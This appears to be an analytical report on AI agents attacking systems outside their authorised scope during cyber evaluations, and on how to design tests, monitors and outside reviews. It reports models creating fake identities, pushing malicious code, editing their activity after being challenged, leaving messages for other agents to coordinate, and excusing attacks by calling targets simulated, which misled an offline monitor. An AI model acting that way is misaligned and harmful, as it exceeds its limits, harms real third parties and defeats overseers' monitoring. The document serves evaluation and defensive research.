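The reasons in the last column help to distinguish models with the same score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver anything, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it thought the attack wouldn't work. A more capable version with the same attitude might go ahead, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did attack more often. In one of the runs where Mythos 5 didn't attack, its reason for holding back is little evidence in its favour, because it wrote that it had no way to create an account and that the idea was dead unless something turned up.

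The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model wrote so much that it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs before reaching the turn limit. By then it had created a fake identity in 27% of runs, and some of those attacks might have gone further with more time.

In AISI's exercises, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol, although it had done far better than Sol in OpenAI's own test. A perfect score on one test of scope therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that Astra attacked more often than Sol, based on tests run before Astra's release. OpenAI may have trained Astra to respect scope in situations that happened to resemble its own test, or Astra may have attacked more freely in AISI's exercises because it had noticed that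 they were fake.

Models that attacked generally treated the outsider as an intended part of the task. Some took a routine message telling them to continue as permission for the attack. Others accepted possible side effects on people besides the target. These justifications don't depend on anyone being simulated, so an evaluator who searched only for the word "simulation" would miss them.

### Anthropic's assessments

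Anthropic built its own replications for its September assessment, including a misconfigured CTF task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Other tasks required probing or breaking the boundary of the test environment, and one scenario drew on the Hugging Face attack. Mythos 5 was again the most willing to go out of bounds.

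The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the statement was true, Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, though it still calls the rates concerning.

The two sets of replications agree about Mythos 5 but differ widely about its successor, Mythos 5.1, which did serious harm in roughly 30% of runs in Anthropic's task but attacked in only one of AISI's 300 runs. Anthropic's task had no legitimate solution, whereas AISI's scenarios gave the model an authorised target. The two teams also counted different actions as harmful. Even so, a roughly hundredfold difference shows that neither rate is a stable property of the model, and an evaluator who had seen only AISI's figure might have thought the problem was solved.

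Anthropic published a separate assessment of the AISI transcripts on 23 October, the same day as AISI's investigation. Anthropic examined the most serious transcript in depth, then the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 went outside the scope of the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

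Lying to a fictional character isn't usually dishonest, so to reach that judgement Anthropic must have thought that calling the maintainer simulated didn't excuse the lies. In September, it had stressed that in its own four incidents Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions or coordinate with other agents. The AISI incident took away some of that reassurance. Mythos 5 edited its activity after someone challenged it, and an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

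### If the model is right, does its conduct matter?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring harm in a replication when the model says that nothing is real. People who shoot each other in video games are no more likely to do it in the street. If a model attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, it can tell the difference and acts accordingly. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that simulation awareness could make their rates higher than they would be in deployment. Astra's 32% is the clearest example, because the model wrote in nearly nine runs out of ten that its tool results were made up, and it would presumably have had much less reason to think so on a real network.

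Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that the targets are simulated. In the real incidents, models wrote the same thing and were wrong. The researchers also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, or about one case in 130, although this traffic was real use. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it is in one.

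The disagreement is partly about a quantity that replications can't measure. Let *q* be the chance that a model calls a real target simulated, and *h* the chance that it attacks after saying so. The rate of real attacks that arise in this way is

*q* × *h*.

We can learn a good deal from a replication about *h*, the share of targets the model attacks when it believes they are simulated. Suppose *h* is 80%, an invented number. If the model mistakes one real target in a hundred for a simulation, it will attack 0.8% of real targets. If it mistakes half of them for simulations, it will attack 40%. The replication would give the same result in both cases. These figures assume that *h* is the same for real targets, which could be wrong if the model is more careful when the evidence for a simulation is weaker.

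To estimate *q*, investigators can look at why the model called the replication simulated. If it noticed a flaw that only a simulation would have, such as two tool results that contradict each other, the same reasoning wouldn't mislead it about a real server. But if it relied on a profile that mentions AI tools, it would reach the same conclusion about thousands of real programmers, and would be right about the replication only by luck. Many of Mythos 5's reasons were of this second kind, and it considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the replays of the incident. Its conduct in the replays is therefore much better evidence about real targets than Astra's.

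A simulation can also lead a model to conclude that its target is real. In one of AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 examined a website's certificate and argued that no exercise could possess the real site's key, so the site had to be the real GitHub. The reasoning was good, but the conclusion was wrong because the simulator had written a convincing certificate check. In another run, Mythos 5 concluded that GitHub was producing its pages on demand and was "NOT. REAL." Every model except Astra stated more often that services were real than that they were simulated.

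Evaluators can look at what a model does after it has concluded that its target is real, when it can no longer use the simulation as an excuse. AISI's paper doesn't give separate attack rates for those runs, and the model often concludes at one point in a trace that the target is real and at another that it is simulated. Sorting attacks by what the model had most recently written about its target would be more informative than the overall rate.

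Another reason to count the conduct is that it was out of scope. A security tester who attacks a system the client excluded has broken the agreement, even if the system turns out to be a decoy. Järviniemi and colleagues make this point about Astra, whose attacks went outside its instructions even if the whole world was invented. This is a sound objection to treating the attacks as harmless play, but it shows only that the model disregarded its limits, not that it was willing to hurt anyone. Evaluators should keep the two findings separate. The finding about limits is also weaker if the model thought the organisers had planted the outsider for it to attack.

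If a model will do almost anything when it believes its target is simulated, a criminal could misuse it by claiming that a real target is simulated. The model's good behaviour towards real people would then depend on its ability to detect the lie.

The July incident allows a rough comparison between simulated and real conduct.

| Model | Real runs with any unsanctioned action | Simulated runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
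|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) | 7% |

The simulations ranked the two models in the right order, which suggests they measure something real. They shouldn't be used to predict how often attacks will happen, because the columns count different things and the simulated runs all began after several failed attempts, when a model might be more likely to resort to an attack. The real runs also weren't independent, since later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI modelled its scenarios on an attack by Mythos 5, so they may fit that model's habits better than another's.

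### Why did the newer models do better?

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they tested and that later Claude models improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

Anthropic had proposed in September that changes to its training tasks reduced biased reasoning. It supported this with the experiment in which it resumed Mythos 5's training with more tasks that teach a model where to stop. The experiment is good evidence that training can reduce the bias, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement in AISI's exercises came from training, because a model could reason more fairly and also be better at recognising a test.

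Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI say that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. They don't claim that this awareness explains the improvement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, much less often than the newer Claude models did in their traces, but it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise. After reading the transcripts of the replayed incident, the researchers also thought that awareness might partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked.

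The size of the improvement limits how much awareness could explain by itself. Suppose that training changed nothing except the model's ability to recognise a test, that a model which recognises one never attacks, and that otherwise it attacks as often as Mythos 5 did. If *u* is the share of runs in which it fails to recognise the test, then

attack rate = *u* × 60%.

For Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3%, *u* would have to be 0.5%, meaning that the model recognised the test in 99.5% of runs. Opus 5, with an attack rate of 1%, would have to recognise it in about 98%. Mythos 5.1's rate is based on a single attack, so its true rate could easily be several times higher, but even at 1.8% the model would have to recognise 97% of the tests. This is possible, since models often recognise tests without saying so. But if Mythos 5.1 recognised 90%, its attack rate in the remaining runs would be about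 3%, far below 60%, and something besides awareness would have to explain the difference.

Awareness could also help explain why Mythos 5.1 looked so much worse in Anthropic's task. A model that suspects a test of its alignment has a reason to behave well, while one that only thinks its targets are simulated may be more willing to attack them. If AISI's scenarios tended to produce the first suspicion and Anthropic's the second, the same model could attack in 0.3% of AISI's set and do serious harm in 30% of Anthropic's. The two teams could check this by exchanging scenarios and recording, for each run, which suspicion the model wrote about before it acted.

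## How should tests and monitors be set up so that traces can be interpreted?

Much of the dispute over what Mythos 5 believed comes from the design of its test. The prompt made a false claim about the internet and didn't say which systems were in scope, and nobody was watching while the model worked. Evaluators can correct all of this before a test starts. They also have to decide what to show the monitor (the person or program that reviews the model's work), because a trace that misleads an investigator can mislead a monitor too.

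### What a monitor should read

For its September assessment, Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through monitors it uses elsewhere. One works offline: Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript after the fact with instructions on what to look for, and a second stage filters what it flags. Another, the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, assesses each action before the agent carries it out and can block it. The table shows the share of actions that each monitor flagged.

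| Incident | Offline monitor, shown the reasoning | Offline monitor, not shown the reasoning | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% | About 50% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | Not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident (no rate given) | No flags | 7% |

The offline monitor flagged one per cent of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 incident, or about 19. Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident, presumably because harmless runs also produce a few flags. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as a reason to allow its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and the tool results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

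This result doesn't show that monitors work better without reasoning. In a hacking test, nearly every action looks like an attack. Anthropic also ran its cyber classifiers on the models' actions alone, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The offline monitor may likewise have flagged Mythos 5 for hacking in general, not for hacking strangers. Anthropic doesn't report the monitor's flag rate for a CTF run that stayed in scope. If the monitor flagged half the actions there too, hiding the reasoning would have made it flag more actions without making it better at telling runs that stayed in scope from runs that didn't.

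The research model's actions looked so much like an ordinary CTF that auto mode, which is instructed to allow intended CTF activity, would have blocked few of them. The offline monitor caught the incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. The actions and tool results alone didn't clearly show that there was a victim.

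Most earlier research supports showing monitors the reasoning. OpenAI found in 2025 that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, and in the sabotage tests from September 2026, seeing the reasoning raised detection from 54% to 99%. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a researcher stood in for a misbehaving model. It concludes that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

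These findings are compatible with the Mythos 5 result. A saboteur's actions can look innocent, so a written plan to do damage gives the monitor information it couldn't get elsewhere. Mythos 5's actions already looked harmful, and its reasoning contained an excuse for them.

It also matters whether the monitor can check the excuse. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, a small model's rationalisations rarely misled Gemini, which had the rules in front of it and could compare the excuse with them. Mythos 5's rationalisations did mislead Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the Gemini version in that study. Opus 4.8 had little to check the excuse against, because the evaluator in the transcript had said there was no internet access and had set no scope.

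A sensible policy would be to let reasoning raise a monitor's suspicion but not lower it. The evaluator would run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and respond if either version raised an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents. The cost is more false alarms. If the two versions wrongly flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of harmless runs, together they flag at most

*f*₁ + *f*₂.

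If two versions of a monitor each flag 1.5% of harmless runs, together they flag at most 3%. But in a hacking test, the version without reasoning could easily flag most harmless runs unless the evaluator gives it a list of the targets the agent may attack. A monitor with that list only needs to check whether the agent has contacted a system that isn't on it, regardless of whether the agent calls that system simulated.

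Anthropic's newest monitor has a similarly narrow purpose: to detect unexpected internet access and aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that this monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, but this is an easy test because the monitor was designed after they happened. The company is also working to make its offline monitor harder to sway, and in the meantime runs an extra classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

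### Removing ambiguity from the test

Several features of the tests made the traces harder to interpret.

| Fault in the test | What it left unclear | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No written scope | Whether the model ignored a limit or had none to ignore | List the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries |
| A false statement about internet access | Whether "simulated" was the model's own conclusion or an echo of the prompt | Check the connection before each evaluation, and write boundaries as instructions |
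| A task with no available solution | Whether the model chose to leave the scope or saw no other way to finish | Confirm that the intended solution works |
| No working way to stop | Whether a model that carried on would have preferred to quit | Provide a stop command that works |

In Anthropic's practices for outside testers, published on 31 August, the company asks for the first three remedies but not for a stop command.

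An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" doesn't become false if a configuration error leaves the internet reachable. A model that goes online anyway can't cite that instruction as evidence that the internet is fake. The rest of the prompt needs the same care. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents also told the models that they were in a simulation, and a model could still rely on that to conclude that the internet was fake.

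Listing the permitted targets may not be enough either. AISI's task named the networks to attack, but Mythos 5 argued that an outside maintainer was also part of the exercise. The prompt should also state that anything not on the list is out of scope, whether it appears real or simulated. A model that attacks an unlisted system would then be breaking a rule even if it believes the system is fake.

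The model also has to remember the rule. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope, the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, and compaction can delete an instruction. The scaffold could copy the scope word for word into every compaction summary and repeat it at intervals. Anthropic tested only single reminders, so it isn't clear how well repeated ones would work over a run of 2,000 actions.

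A scaffold should keep checking during a run that the target responds, and pause the run if it doesn't. In the incidents with the research model and the early Opus 4.6, the targets stopped working partway through the run, so checking beforehand that the task could be solved wouldn't have prevented either incident.

If every prompt spells out the limits, evaluators learn whether a model obeys them but not whether it would look for them unprompted, which Opus 4.7 hardly ever did. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within scope, but it has now added a misconfigured CTF task to its pre-release tests. Deliberately confusing tasks like this are useful, but evaluators should run them only where the model cannot reach any real system.

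### Letting the model stop

When the research model lost its target, it had no way to abort the task. To see whether this mattered, Anthropic edited the instructions to say that the model could end the task with a particular command if it believed a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid justification and was told it would face no penalty.

Anthropic then restarted the model from the point where it discovered that its target was down, and it ended the task within four turns in every run. When restarted from the later point where it was investigating whether the internet was real, the model ended the task within ten turns in 40% of runs.

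Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to engage with systems that might be real. The first result doesn't need that explanation, because the model had only just lost its target and wasn't yet debating whether the internet was real. It shows that the model would quit an impossible task if it had permission. If concern for strangers had been the main reason for quitting, the model should have been more willing to quit later, when it was considering whether the internet was real. It was less willing, even with more turns in which to quit, perhaps because it had by then found another way to continue.

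The edit also combined a command, a promise of no penalty and a suggestion that the environment might be faulty. Testing these separately would show which made the difference. Anthropic reports this experiment only for the research model, so Mythos 5 might have responded differently.

A stop command could lower capability scores if models used it to abandon hard tasks they could have solved. Suppose a model would succeed in 40% of its runs, but with a stop command available it gives up early in a quarter of those. Its score falls to 30%, although its ability hasn't changed. Evaluators can estimate this loss by offering the same command on tasks they know are working. Anthropic once had a related worry about training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. Weak early evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazier, but the company no longer thinks they were a major cause.

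The main benefit of a working stop command for interpreting traces is that it gives the model an alternative to continuing. The early Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's machine after its attempt to abort had failed, so an investigator can't tell whether it would have attacked if the attempt had succeeded. If a model ignores a working stop command and attacks strangers, an investigator can't excuse the attack by saying the model had no alternative.

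Anthropic's wording covered only a broken environment. Evaluators could extend it to cases where the agent suspects it has reached a system outside the exercise, and have the scaffold pause the run while a person checks. This would also give investigators a record of when the agent had doubts, so they would not have to reconstruct this afterwards.

### Watching tests as they run

In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI shared a simple failure. No person or program was fully monitoring the agents in real time, and it wasn't clear that anyone could have stopped them. His rule is "Don't test without monitoring, and don't monitor without control". He thought AISI's incident would not have happened if it had changed its practice as soon as OpenAI disclosed the Hugging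 Face breach a few days earlier.

Comparing the three cases supports Martin's view. Anthropic's test environments were open to the internet by mistake, AISI opened its environment on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed one. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not necessarily OpenAI's. Anthropic has acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

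How quickly a monitor has to respond depends on the incident. If the actions were evenly spaced over a run of 10 to 34 hours, Mythos 5 published its package 7 to 24 hours after making its plan, so someone who checked the run every few hours could have stopped it. Opus 4.7 began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company, which would be 7 to 25 minutes. Stopping that would have required an automatic block or a person watching almost constantly.

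After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It has since moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and resumed testing. It now asks outside testers to block every connection except the one to the model itself, unless a test needs the internet, and to verify this before each evaluation. During the run, a monitor that has been given the test's scope should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. That would include Irregular, which built the environments in all four incidents.

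AISI staff now have to justify giving models internet access instead of treating it as the default. AISI had once judged the risk of open access acceptable, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. By October, Anthropic reported that open access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In its August report, AISI also said that it was introducing finer network controls for its cyber ranges, live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions, and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

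Monitoring during training needs more care, because a model penalized for what the monitor detects may learn to hide it. Anthropic has put a version of its live classifier into higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The company had already found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this. Developers should tell evaluators which models such errors affected.

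### Reporting what the model did and what it wrote

An incident report is easier to check if it separates the model's actions, its written statements, the results of later tests and the investigators' conclusions. A report on the PyPI incident could start with the upload and the systems that installed the package, then give the model's statements about a simulation and the results of the reruns, and end with the inference that the model's reasoning was biased. A reader who disagrees with that inference can still use everything else. Anthropic's July report did not separate the model's statements from its beliefs.

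*If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against the opposite mistake of inferring misalignment from a harmful action alone. A model may have acted for a benign reason, and researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The post argues for more of this follow-up work, which it calls model forensics. Martin, by contrast, is mainly interested in who is responsible. He wants whoever owns an agent to answer for what it does, much as parents answer for small children. This wouldn't require anyone to establish what the agent believed.

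Even an account of the actions can contain errors. On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details in its assessment. The research model had tried to get into several neighbouring systems but succeeded with only one, and PyPI had removed the malicious package in less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes.

Published transcripts help outsiders find such mistakes and propose other interpretations. Transcripts of real attacks may contain working credentials and people's private data, so evaluators will often have to redact or withhold them. They can still publish the full prompt, the scope, the wording of any follow-up questions and the edits they made before each rerun. They should also state whether quoted reasoning is raw or summarised.

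Reports that rely on a model grader should give its error rates, so that readers can correct the results. If the grader catches a share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, a reported rate *r* implies a true rate of

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Small percentages mean very little without the grader's error rate. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In Anthropic's simulated CTF tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. With this grader, the true rate would be about 91%, which leads to much the same conclusion. Opus 4.7's reasoning questioned who owned the system or had authorised the attack in 1.5% of reruns. The true rate there would be about 0.6%, less than half the reported rate, and it would be zero if the grader wrongly flagged 1.5% instead of 1%. Anthropic wrote that its scores for biased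 reasoning seemed well calibrated when people reviewed individual transcripts, but did not report how often the grader was wrong.

### Outside review

METR's *Updates* page lists a framework, dated 28 July 2026, for outside investigations of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR also wants them to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations first to establish the basic facts.

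Being able to run the model is especially important for studying what it believes. Someone who has only the published Mythos 5 transcript can judge whether the model's arguments were good, but can't change the evidence and rerun the model to see whether it stops.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was of the narrower kind, and it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, while the public version was limited to thirty.

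The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, a pressure that no contract can remove. They acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Two other METR reviews, neither about the hacking incidents, show how much the terms can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions. It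 used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see how much of the case they were missing.

METR's investigation covers all four of Anthropic's incidents. The two organisations had signed an agreement by 10 September for an initial eight weeks, which would have ended by early November if work began straight away. They can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. In August, AISI was still settling the scope of METR's review of AISI's own incident. In early December, METR's home page featured the OpenAI investigation but no report on the Anthropic or AISI incidents, though the page shows only a selection of METR's work.
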